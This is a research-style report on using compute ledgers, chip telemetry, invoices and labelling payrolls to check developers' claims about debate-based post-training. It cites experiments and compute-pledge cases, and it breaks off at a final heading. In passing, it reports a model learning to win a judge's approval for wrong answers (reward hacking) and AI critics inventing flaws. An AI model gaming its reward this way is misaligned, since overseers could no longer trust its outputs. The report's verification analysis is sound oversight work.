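# Using compute and workload records to check claims about how an AI model was post-trained

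## What a post-training claim says and which records bear on it

Developers build large language models in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. Post-training covers everything the developer does afterwards to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Much of the work of making a model helpful, honest and safe happens in post-training. Both stages run on specialised AI chips and leave traces such as bills, job logs, chip readings, electricity use and saved copies of the model.

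When a developer says that it post-trained a model with a costly method of oversight, someone who tries out the finished model cannot easily tell whether that is true. Compute and workload records might help, provided that a developer who skipped the work could not produce equally good records for much less money.

### Debate and expert judgement as sources of reward

Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as rewarding a model for desirable outputs and penalising it for undesirable ones. The model generates a rollout (a piece of text or a sequence of actions), something scores the rollout, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

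The resources needed for training depend heavily on where the score comes from. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem with very little compute, but no program can check whether medical advice is sound, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to do the scoring. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual method, in which people compare pairs of outputs, the reward model learns their preferences, and its scores guide the training of the main model. Expert-assisted reward modelling uses the same method, with comparisons made by specialists who may have help from AI.

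*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) argues that such help becomes necessary once models begin to surpass the people meant to supervise them. But it is imperfect. Human labels are expensive, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, and AI critics that help people find flaws sometimes report flaws that don't exist. An earlier paper, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), cites a case in which an AI critic outperformed individual humans, yet people working with it did no better than the critic alone. A developer might therefore pay for experts and gain little, which makes it tempting to skip them.

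In debate training, the reward depends on the outcome of an argument. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google Gemini model on mathematics problems in two roles. As "Alice" it wrote a solution, and as "Bob" it wrote a critique of it. A weaker judge model with fixed weights read both and decided whether Alice's answer was right. The researchers sampled the judge eight times per rollout and used the average as the reward, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Both roles then contributed to updating the same weights.

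In a comparison run without Bob, the judge read the solution alone, and the model soon learned to win approval for wrong answers (reward hacking). With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy on unseen problems peaked about two percentage points higher.

### One claim in four parts

Suppose that a developer releases a model and announces: "We trained this model on N judged debates." The sentence has four parts, and each can be false while the others are true:

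- **Amount:** the developer used as much compute as it says.
- **Kind of work:** the compute went to reinforcement learning, and not to pre-training or to serving customers.
- **Method:** the reinforcement learning was debate, and not a cheaper way of scoring rollouts.
- **Effect:** the results of the debates changed the weights of the released model.

The amount of compute used in a training stage depends on what one counts. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that the reinforcement-learning stage of a Cantonese language model took 1,697 GPU-hours, or 2,472 with the failed attempts included. (A GPU-hour is one graphics chip in use for an hour.) A developer could honestly report either figure, though the larger is 46% higher.

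The kind of work a chip is doing can be hard to identify from its activity, because reinforcement learning mixes inference, which means running a model to produce output without changing its weights, with updates to those weights. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes using some workers only to generate rollouts while a separate trainer applies the updates. In the second reinforcement-learning stage of the Cantonese project, generation took 373 of the 462 seconds in a typical training step for the smaller model, and 770 of 889 for the larger. A measurement that sorted chip activity into "training" and "inference" would put most of this training run under inference, together with ordinary customer traffic, even though no one was trying to disguise it.

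The two runs that Kenton and colleagues compared used the same starting model, judge and problems. They differed in a critique of at most 150 words and the rewards that followed from it. The word "debate" can also refer to either a single critique or a long exchange. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave a judge most of the benefit and that further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable, at least when the judge was only labelling answers and no training took place. N critiques and N long exchanges would use very different amounts of compute, so a developer claiming N debates would have to specify which kind for anyone to check the claim.

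Without any dishonesty, a developer can spend compute on training that has no effect on the released model. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), the technical report on an open model for Indian languages called Evon, contains several examples. Evon's developers trained a judge model and then trained a version of Evon against its verdicts, but that version is not part of the release. In training that version, they tried a 70:30 mix of prompts scored by the judge and prompts scored by a program. The training software discards groups of rollouts that all earn the same reward, since these carry no information about which rollout was better. It discarded 35–49% of the program-scored groups and none of the judged ones, so the mix that affected the weights was roughly 80:20. An earlier fine-tuning job ran for 2,665 steps, but the developers carried forward the weights from step 2,400,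 so the last tenth of the job did not affect the released model.

### The records and who controls them

| Record | Contents | Who controls it | Part of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices and chip inventories | Number and type of chips, rental periods, payments | Cloud provider and developer; developer and chip seller if it owns the chips | Amount, as a ceiling |
| Scheduler logs | Which job held which chips, and when | Whoever runs the cluster | Amount |
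| Job metadata | Job name, owner, settings, stated purpose | Developer | Kind of work and method, on the developer's word |
| Chip telemetry | Power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, as the chip reports them | Developer or cloud provider | Amount, kind of work |
| Outside power measurements | Electricity drawn by a chip, server or building | Data-centre operator, electricity supplier, or a verifier with its own meters | Amount, kind of work |
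| Saved checkpoints | Copies of the weights at intervals during training | Developer | Effect |
| Transcripts | Text of the debates, judge's votes, rewards | Developer | Method; effect, if they match the checkpoints |

A developer can compile the first few of these into a compute ledger, a single account of which jobs used which chips, for how long and for what purpose.

The table shows that outsiders can hold the records that bear on amount, but the party whose claim is in doubt holds those that bear on method and effect. Even the outside records are less independent than they look. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) note that cloud providers already collect much of the relevant data for billing and performance monitoring. They add that these data are less useful where the provider and the developer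 are close partners or the same company.

Power measurements alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The same paper says that nobody has systematically tested how well automatic classifiers of chip activity work when someone deliberately disguises that activity.

One way around the problem of custody is to use chips that help verify their own workloads. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips with secure features that could support verifiable reports of the compute, data and training techniques behind a model. This requires hardware that resists tampering by well-resourced owners, which the paper treats as an open research problem. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues,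 2025) also lists classifying and verifying computing workloads as unsolved problems.

Even honest records may not agree perfectly. For the Evon fine-tuning job, for example, the developers' records end at step 2,665, the job log ends at step 2,660, and the last saved checkpoint is from step 2,600.

### From chip-hours to FLOP

A chip-hour is one AI chip allocated or active for one hour, and the two definitions can give different totals. Evon's ledger records 4,977 allocated GPU-hours for one stage, which includes time spent starting up and recovering from faults.

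Chip-hours measure occupation. The usual unit for the computation itself is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. To convert, one needs the chip's peak rate and its utilisation, the share of that peak which the job achieves:

$$\text{FLOP} = \text{chip-hours} \times 3600 \times \text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Evon's fine-tuning took about 17,205 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200 chips, which each peak at 989 trillion FLOP per second. The developers measured utilisation between 30.9% and 32.5%. At 31.5%, the fine-tuning used about $1.9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP.

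Utilisation is the most uncertain term in this calculation. Erben and colleagues give 20–60% as typical for training language models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a far wider range across all kinds of work, from below 1% to around 90%. Evon's released reinforcement-learning run took 763 GPU-hours. Someone who knew only that number and allowed for utilisation from 1% to 90% would estimate that the run used between about $3 \times 10^{19}$ and $2.4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP.

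Utilisation can also be measured in two ways. During training, chips often repeat calculations because storing the earlier results would take too much memory. Hardware utilisation counts these repeats and model utilisation does not. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at $10^{25}$ FLOP for which the chips actually performed $1.5 \times 10^{25}$. A developer that wanted to exaggerate how heavily it used its chips would quote the hardware figure, which in this example is 50% higher for the same training. The gap should be smaller for debate than for pre-training, because generating arguments and verdicts is inference, for which the two measures are normally equal.

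### Upper limits and lower limits

Most of the research on such records addresses the opposite lie, in which a developer trains more than it admits. The standard method is compute accounting. A verifier adds up the declared and checked uses of a data centre, compares the total with what the chips could have done, and looks for a remainder large enough to hide a forbidden training run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes this as a way to verify negative claims, such as that a developer trained no model above a given size. This method sets an upper limit on activity, but supporting the developer's claim of N debates requires a lower limit, which means evidence that at least that much work of the kind described took place.

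Methods for detecting under-reported compute need to be adapted before they are used to check that a developer did the training it claims, because the cautious assumption is reversed. Erben and colleagues wrote about the EU's AI Act, which sets extra requirements for models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, so they worry about under-reporting and undeclared runs. Where jobs using different number formats share a chip, they recommend assuming the peak rate of the smallest format. That may overstate the compute, which is the safer error for a regulator looking for large models. But if a developer claims to have trained a model with debate, the same assumption could overstate its work by a factor of two, since chips typically run 8-bit formats at double the 16-bit rate.

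Likewise, an invoice for too few chip-hours would refute the claim of N debates, but an invoice for enough chip-hours wouldn't confirm it, because the chips could have sat idle or been used for another project.

Baker and colleagues offer the clearest map of the two problems. They split verification into four subgoals:

- **1.A:** the declared work took place as declared, and the models and outputs came from it.
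- **1.B:** the declared work has the properties that the rules require.
- **2.A:** no large undeclared work ran on known clusters.
- **2.B:** no large undeclared clusters exist.

Checking an upper limit on everything a developer does requires all four. Baker and colleagues say that 1.A is enough for "positive rules", which only require that some work be run.

That is nearly right for the debate claim. Amount, kind of work and effect all fall under 1.A. Method seems to need some of 1.B as well, because a verifier could confirm that a program ran exactly as declared and still have to judge whether its output counts as debate. A secret cluster, the concern of 2.B, would not change the fact that the N debates took place, but it could make the claim about effect false if the developer used it for further training that undid what the model had learned from them. Subgoal 2.A also helps indirectly,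 since a developer whose chips are all accounted for has less compute available to fabricate a convincing record.

If the chips themselves cannot be trusted, Baker and colleagues' main proposal for 1.A is to re-run random samples of the declared work. They discuss inflated declarations mainly because an inflated entry could hide something else.

Their methods are also designed for a larger scale, with thousands of chips running for several months. A thousand chips running for one month is about 730,000 chip-hours, nearly a thousand times Evon's reinforcement-learning run. Leading developers train on far more chips than were used for Evon, but debate might still be a small share of their clusters' work. Baker and colleagues warn that when methods rely on sampling and approximation, small violations may be hard to tell from statistical noise.

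## How much compute debate and expert-assisted reward modelling should leave behind

To judge whether a record of N debates is believable, a checker first needs to estimate how many chip-hours those debates should take. The number is surprisingly small for a large developer, and it is uncertain by a factor of ten or more because chips generate text inefficiently and the inefficiency varies a lot between systems. Expert-assisted reward modelling should take even fewer chip-hours, since most of its cost is human labour.

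### One reinforcement-learning step

Reinforcement learning repeats a short cycle hundreds or thousands of times. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, divide each cycle, or step, into four phases:

1. **Rollout.** The current model writes several answers to each prompt in a batch. This is inference.
2. **Scoring.** A program, a reward model or a judge gives each answer a reward. If a model does the scoring, this is inference too.
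3. **Update.** The training software compares the rewards, works out how each weight contributed to the better and worse answers, and adjusts the weights. This is training in the strict sense.
4. **Weight transfer.** The software copies the new weights to the chips that generate rollouts. The copying involves almost no arithmetic, but a model with 100 billion weights in a 16-bit format takes up 200 gigabytes, so it produces a burst of network traffic at every step.

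Even the update phase can contain some inference. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an optional pass in which a fixed reference copy of the model processes the new answers before the weights change.

In the simplest arrangement the phases run one after another, and the time for a step is their sum:

$$T_{\text{step}} = T_{\text{rollout}} + T_{\text{scoring}} + T_{\text{update}} + T_{\text{transfer}}$$

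Many systems overlap rollouts and updates to save time. RhymeRL, which He and colleagues built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and ByteDance, runs them on separate groups of chips, so the rollout chips only do inference.

### Rollouts take most of the time

Rollouts are consistently the largest phase in published measurements, but their measured size varies. Lengths in the table are in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

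| Source | Model or workload | Length of answers | Rollout share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 32 billion parameters, mathematics | Up to 16K tokens | 91% |
| He and colleagues | 32 billion parameters, code | Up to 16K tokens | 84% |
| He and colleagues | Longer runs of the same kind | Limit of 32K or more | Over 95% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | 8 billion parameters, 8 H100 chips | Up to 16,384 tokens | 81% |
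| *CantoneseLLM v2* | 30 billion parameters (3 billion active), 16 H100 chips | Up to 16,384 tokens | 87% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Production requests | Short | 49% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | The same, with long reasoning | Longer | 58% |

Answer length explains much of the spread. Gholipour and colleagues attribute their lower figures to the short answers in their data, and cite earlier studies with shares of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90%. The share can also change within a single run as answers get longer. In one run that He and colleagues followed, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to 10,000 over 320 steps.

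Rollouts are slow because a model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip must fetch weights and stored context from memory, and its arithmetic units are idle for most of that time. Answers also differ in length, so chips that finish early sit idle until the longest answer is done. In a study by He and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter model was trained on 64 chips, and the first chip to finish was idle for about 76% of the rollout phase. They also report that more than 46% of chip capacity went unused across existing systems of this type. An accurate ledger of reinforcement learning will therefore contain many chip-hours in which the chips did little computation.

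The shares also give a rough idea of utilisation, which the conversion from FLOP to chip-hours depends on. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token takes about 6, because the software has to run the model forwards and then work backwards through it. If the same chips do both jobs and every generated token is used in the update, then

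$$\frac{T_{\text{rollout}}}{T_{\text{update}}} \approx \frac{2/u_{\text{rollout}}}{6/u_{\text{update}}} = \frac{u_{\text{update}}}{3\,u_{\text{rollout}}}$$

where $u$ is utilisation. Suppose that updates run at 30% utilisation, close to what Evon's developers measured during fine-tuning. A rollout share of 84–91% then implies that the chips generated text at only 1–2% of their peak rate, with idle time included. A share of about half implies something nearer 10%.

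The Cantonese project allows a more direct check. Each step in its main reinforcement-learning stage produced 192 rollouts of up to 16,384 tokens, or at most 3.1 million tokens. Generating that many tokens with the 8-billion-parameter model takes about $5 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP. Generation took 373 seconds, in which eight chips with a peak of about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second could have performed $3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, so utilisation was at most about 1.7%. The same calculation gives about 0.15% for the larger model, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters per token. Both figures leave out attention, whose compute grows with the length of the text. Including it might double the second figure, which would still be far below 1%.

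These were small runs, with 12 to 24 rollouts per chip. A large developer can generate many more answers at once, and so do more arithmetic for each read from memory. For such a developer, 10% seems possible, though probably optimistic.

### What debate adds to the step

Debate changes the rollout and scoring phases by adding at least one critique that the chips must generate and the judge must read. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) says this kind of training takes a lot of compute because every prompt requires several turns among several models.

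Much of the extra work is rereading. If a debate has $k$ turns of $t$ tokens each, the second speaker reads $t$ tokens, the third reads $2t$, and the judge reads all $kt$. The total is

$$t + 2t + \dots + kt = \frac{k(k+1)}{2}\,t$$

Participants read three turns' worth of text in a two-turn debate and 21 in a six-turn debate. Reading a token takes about as many FLOP as writing one but is much faster, because a chip can process a whole passage at once. Software can also store and reuse the results of earlier reading. Long debates should therefore add more to the FLOP count than to the chip-hours.

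The Google DeepMind experiments with "Alice" and "Bob" show how hard it would be to estimate compute from debate transcripts. The 150-word limit on Bob's critique applied only to the part the judge saw. Kenton and colleagues let both players reason privately first, without that limit. A developer that kept only the visible debate would have recorded only a small part of the text its chips generated.

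The number of debates is also ambiguous, because debates can share text. For each prompt, the researchers' software picked one turn at random and sampled several versions of it. If it picked Alice's solution, it generated several solutions, each with its own critique and verdicts. If it picked Bob's critique, it generated one solution and several critiques of it. With eight versions per prompt, one prompt of each kind would give 16 judged debates but only nine solutions. Only the picked turn contributed to the update. A developer could truthfully report 16 debates, and a verifier who multiplied 16 by the length of a full debate would overestimate both how much text was generated and how much was used for training.

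The judge's share of the compute could vary widely. In Kenton and colleagues' comparison run without Bob, the judge's visible responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training. In another experiment, they weakened the judge by limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The eight verdicts on each rollout could therefore total 24,000 words or fewer than 400. An extra round of rebuttal helped with the weakened judge but made no difference with the standard one, so a developer that uses less compute on its judge may have reason to use more on its debaters.

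The comparison run used the same judge, so the judge's compute is not evidence of debate. Debate also made training longer, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players stable, and only about half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. Kenton and colleagues say that debate needed more steps to reach its best accuracy, so the total compute depends on the number of steps as well as the number of debates.

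A judge model may run on chips the developer doesn't own. *CantoneseLLM v2* reports that, in an earlier stage of the Cantonese project, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored four candidate answers to each of 60,850 prompts. This kind of work appears on an outside company's bill, not in the developer's scheduler logs.

### Published runs with very small footprints

Small experiments show that a model can learn from debates with very little compute. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems, look at two conflicting solutions and then answer again. The rollouts had a similar structure to debate before a judge, but a program checked the answers instead. At each step the models wrote eight first answers to each of 256 prompts, or 2,048 in all. The software then built debates from 128 prompts and generated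 four responses to each debate for the smallest model and eight for the others. That added at most 512 responses (25%) for the smallest model and 1,024 (50%) for the others.

Fewer and fewer of those responses had any effect as training went on. As the models got better at settling the disagreements, more groups of responses earned identical rewards, and the software dropped those groups from the update even though generating them had used compute.

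Liu and colleagues also ran a shorter version, comparing 125 steps of debate training with 200 steps of ordinary training. Excluding answers that the software generated and then discarded, the debate version used at most 384,000 rollouts and the ordinary version about 410,000. The debate-trained model was still more accurate when several copies of it debated, averaging 55.8% across four mathematics tests, against 52.9% for the other model. High compute use is therefore not a reliable sign of debate training, even compared with ordinary training of the same model on the same problems.

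*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports even lower compute use. In its method, several copies of a model debate, and the model is then trained to prefer answers that agree with the majority. This took between 0.73 and 1.68 GPU-hours, while a single-agent method called TTRL took between 2.2 and 7.7. A company could therefore truthfully say that it had "post-trained on debate" after less than two hours on one GPU.

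Debate can use substantial compute even when no model is trained. The experiments in *When Debate Helps* (2026), which only ran existing models, used an estimated 900 GPU-hours. Chip-hours spent on debate are therefore poor evidence that a model was trained on the debates, and a developer has ordinary reasons to run debates that it never trains on. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, practitioners mostly use self-play, in which a model plays both sides, to produce synthetic data for training weaker models. In that case, workload records would show a period of inference followed, perhaps weeks later, by a short fine-tuning job.

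### An estimate for one million debates

None of these small runs shows what debate would cost a leading developer, but a rough calculation can. The inputs are illustrative:

- one million debates;
- 6,000 generated tokens per debate, with private reasoning included;
- a model with 100 billion active parameters, meaning those it uses for any one token;
- chips with a peak of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, running at 10% utilisation.

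At 2 FLOP per parameter per generated token, the debaters' work comes to

$$2 \times 10^{11} \times 6{,}000 \times 10^{6} = 1.2 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

At $10^{14}$ useful FLOP per second, one chip would need 12 million seconds, or about 3,300 hours, to run the debates. A cluster of 100,000 chips provides 2.4 million chip-hours a day, so the debates would take up 0.14% of one day's capacity, or two minutes on the whole cluster.

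The judge and the updates add to this. If the judge has 10 billion active parameters, reads 2,000 tokens of visible argument and writes eight verdicts of 1,000 tokens, it adds $2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, or about 560 chip-hours at the same utilisation. A judge as large as the debaters would need ten times as much compute, which is more than generating the debates takes. Training on all 6,000 tokens of every debate takes $3.6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, but only about 3,300 chip-hours at 30% utilisation. With the smaller judge, the total is $5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP and about 7,200 chip-hours. It would be lower if, as in the Google DeepMind experiments, only some turns contributed to the updates.

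The next table varies the inputs for the debaters' generation alone.

| Debates | Tokens per debate | Utilisation | FLOP | Chip-hours | Share of one day on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6,000 | 10% | $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ | 330 | 0.014% |
| 1 million | 6,000 | 10% | $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ | 3,300 | 0.14% |
| 1 million | 6,000 | 1% | $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ | 33,000 | 1.4% |
| 1 million | 60,000 | 10% | $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ | 33,000 | 1.4% |
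| 10 million | 60,000 | 10% | $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ | 330,000 | 14% |
| 1 million | 1 million | 10% | $2 \times 10^{23}$ | 560,000 | 23% |

The third and fourth rows have the same number of chip-hours, although one involves ten times as much debate as the other. Someone who saw only an invoice for 33,000 chip-hours could not tell whether it was for a million long debates on an efficient system or a million short ones on an inefficient one.

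Better software widens the gap further. A model often gives nearly the same answer when a prompt comes up again later in training, so RhymeRL drafts the new answer from the old one and has the model check many drafted tokens at once. He et al. found that 75–95% of tokens could be reused, and that the whole system, which also spreads long answers more evenly across chips, ran up to 2.6 times faster than existing ones. A developer that adopted such software could halve its chip-hours without running fewer debates.

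Even at 100% utilisation, the million debates in the second row would take 333 chip-hours, or half that if the chips ran at double speed in an 8-bit format. A developer whose records showed only 100 chip-hours could not have generated them. But this minimum is a weak test, because real systems run far below their peak. A developer that claimed a million debates but ran only 100,000, at 10% utilisation, would also have used 333 chip-hours and would pass.

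### When debate would stand out

A million short debates would not be noticeable among the other jobs on a large cluster. Over a month, 100,000 chips provide about 73 million chip-hours, and the full estimate of 7,200 chip-hours is 0.01% of that. If a verifier could reliably notice a discrepancy of 1%, which is generous given how much utilisation varies, the developer would have to claim about 100 million such debates before the verifier could tell that they had not been run.

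The same million debates would take about 1% of a month's work on a cluster of 1,000 chips, or nearly 6% if the debaters and the judge ran at 1% utilisation. So compute accounting could be informative for a small developer, or for a large one that set aside a separate cluster for the work and let a verifier meter it.

In future, the length of debates may matter more than their number. In their commentary on the experiments, Kenton and colleagues point out that a single attempt at a long task, such as a programming project, can run to millions of tokens. In the last row of the table, each debate is a million tokens long. Generating the debates alone would take nearly a quarter of a day on 100,000 chips, or about 0.8% of a month, and training on the results would add substantially more. A claim to have overseen long tasks by debate should therefore be easier to refute from compute records than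 a claim about mathematics problems, provided the developer says how long the debates were.

The finished model is little help in either case. Kenton and colleagues keep only Alice's first answer when the model is in use, so customers would never see a critique, and serving them would take the same compute as for a model trained without debate.

### Paying for expert judgement

When a model judges the debates, people have little to do in the training loop. Kenton and colleagues expect people to design the debate rules, audit the results and revise the protocol, because reading every long transcript would be impractical. Expert-assisted reward modelling relies on people for the judgements themselves, so its balance of human work and compute is very different.

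Suppose specialists make 50,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, spend half an hour on each and earn $100 an hour. These numbers, and the price of $3 per chip-hour used below, are assumptions chosen to show the proportions. The specialists would work 25,000 hours and cost $2.5 million.

This work would need little compute. If each answer has 2,000 tokens, the comparisons contain 200 million tokens. Training a reward model with 100 billion active parameters on them once takes $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, or about 110 chip-hours at 30% utilisation. If an AI assistant also writes a 2,000-token critique of every answer to help the experts, generating the critiques takes about another 110 chip-hours at 10% utilisation. The training and critiques together would cost about $670, less than a thousandth of the experts' pay.

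The conclusion holds even if the assumptions change a lot. If each comparison took three minutes and the people making them earned $20 an hour, the comparisons would still cost $50,000, about 75 times as much as the computing. If the developer trained the reward model a hundred times to find the best settings, it would spend about $33,000 on chips, still little more than 1% of the specialists' pay in the first example.

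The Cantonese project offers some evidence that human judgement can be scarcer than compute. Its developers had enough compute to run reinforcement learning on two models, but *CantoneseLLM v2* says that they collected no human preference labels because they lacked the resources. They used Gemini to do the scoring instead. This was one small team working in a language with few written materials, so the case doesn't show what human labels cost in general.

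Reinforcement learning with the finished reward model may use a lot of compute, but that compute provides no evidence about the experts. Elasky and colleagues note that developers often collect human labels offline, before the training that uses them. The reward model then scores rollouts in the same way whether its training data came from surgeons, casual workers or another model. A developer that replaced its experts with an AI labeller would leave almost the same chip records, except for some extra inference during labelling.

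Payroll and invoices from labelling companies are therefore better evidence of the amount of expert work. They record expert time, the scarce input, directly, and an outside company may hold a copy. They also set a more useful lower limit than chip-hours do. An invoice for 2,500 hours could not support a claim of 50,000 half-hour comparisons, because those would take 25,000 hours and a software change would not make the experts read ten times faster.

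A count of labels or examples is much easier to inflate than a count of hours. The fine-tuning data for the Cantonese models include 262 rows in a category called "expert-authored". The project's report discloses that the team wrote 19 questions and carefully rewrote the answers. Gemini then produced 112 more examples from questions and short hints that the team had checked, and the developers included each of the 131 examples twice. A verifier who knew only the number of rows would greatly overestimate the time experts had spent writing.

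Expert hours also have limits as evidence. An invoice can show that a developer paid cardiologists for 25,000 hours, but not whether they read the answers carefully or only approved what an AI assistant suggested. It also can't show that their judgements ended up in the reward model that trained the released system. To check that, a verifier would need the individual judgements, with who made each one and when, along with the reward model and the training job that used them.

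## What developers have recorded and disclosed about their compute

The leading AI companies have published a few figures on how they divide their compute, mostly as percentages. To use a percentage as evidence, a checker has to know what it is a share of, what period it covers and who calculated it. Much smaller teams published the records that give chip-hours for each training stage.

### OpenAI's pledge to its superalignment team

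In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It disbanded the team in May 2024.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article, cites about six people familiar with the team who said OpenAI never allocated that compute. They said the team got far less through the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter. They also said executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra GPU capacity between budget meetings.

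One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. The team had to guess whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1–2% for three years and most of it in the fourth. The table compares these interpretations in chip-years (one chip for one year), assuming for illustration that OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023.

| Reading of the pledge | Chips for the team in the first year | Total over four years |
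|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20,000 | 80,000 chip-years |
| 5% each year | 5,000 | 20,000 chip-years |
| 1–2% for three years, the rest of the 20% in the fourth | 1,000–2,000 | 20,000 chip-years |

A second difficulty is that "secured to date" fixes the denominator at the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. If the 100,000 chips had multiplied at that rate, the company would have had 4 million chip-years over the four years. The pledge would have been 2% of that on the most generous reading and 0.5% on the other two.

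A New Yorker investigation published in April 2026 gave a figure for the compute the team received. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) credits the investigation to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to Tech Brew's summary, the team got around 1–2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware. That matches the first-year share under the last reading in the table. On that reading, OpenAI hadn't yet broken its promise when it closed the team, although few people who saw the announcement in 2023 would have understood the promise that way. All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never had close to 20%.

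A team with 1% of a company's chips could have well under 1% of its FLOP if those chips are old. Nvidia's A100, for example, has about a third of the peak rate of its successor, the H100.

OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman posted that safety work had to keep rising to match the stakes of each new model, and argued for closer testing of the models in development. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company also said it had folded the superalignment researchers into its wider research arm. Alignment work done elsewhere in the company might count towards the promised 20%, but the merger removed the only budget line that anyone could have compared with that promise.

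This case is easier to check than a claim about debate, because the only question was whether a named team received a stated amount of compute. An outsider with access to OpenAI's quarterly allocations could have answered most of that question if the company had said in advance how it would count the compute.

### Anthropic's figures for one week in July

Anthropic went further than a pledge in September 2026, when it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how much of its AI research and development is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. The company said it included compute allocation because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

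From 13 to 20 July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research and development compute for safety research, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. The research and development total excludes compute used to serve customers, so safety research had a smaller share of the company's total compute.

Published accounts differ on what a second figure, 12%, measures. 凤凰网 describes it as safety research's share of AI-driven research and development, meaning the work that AI itself carries out. Park (2026) does the same in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a detailed summary for Korean programmers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead describes it as the AI-driven share of all research and development compute.

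If the first claim is right, 12% of the compute used for AI-driven work went to safety. Safety received 6% of all research compute, so AI-driven work can have used at most half of the total. If the second is right, AI-driven work used 12% of research compute, and the figure doesn't measure safety work.

The split depends on how Anthropic sorts its work. Park says that to check it, outsiders would need definitions of the categories, published with the figures, and a chance to rerun the sorting classifier on a random subsample. Rerunning it would show whether the classifier gives consistent answers, but not whether the job descriptions it works from are true.

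Anthropic says 6% is a conservative figure for safety research's share of its compute. 凤凰网 explains that the company left out work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the separate compute for safety classifiers, which are models that screen for harmful use. Anthropic also points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, so its share of compute understates the effort.

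The first exclusion matters a great deal for claims about debate training. In Google DeepMind's experiments, debate training made the judge harder to fool and the model better at mathematics. Under Anthropic's rule, such training would probably count as dual-purpose work and add nothing to the safety share. A developer could therefore run millions of debates without changing the published safety share. It could also raise that share through research unconnected to any released model.

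Other ways of classifying compute also leave out small entries. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit the compute that companies spend on making models more capable. They would rather count a harmless activity as capabilities work than miss a real one, and they treat activities that need little compute as negligible. Both choices are sensible for slowing AI progress, but a checker looking for a million short debates needs the small entries that they leave out.

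The 6% safety category is coarse, as a rough calculation shows. Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026 was just under $10 billion by You's estimate, or about $760 million a week. The research group Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the company spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on compute for inference, a research share of 60%. If that share still held in July 2026, 6% of a week's research compute cost about $27 million. The million debates estimated earlier, with a small judge and the training updates, would cost about $22,000 at $3 per chip-hour, less than a thousandth of the safety category for one week.

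### How quickly an allocation can change

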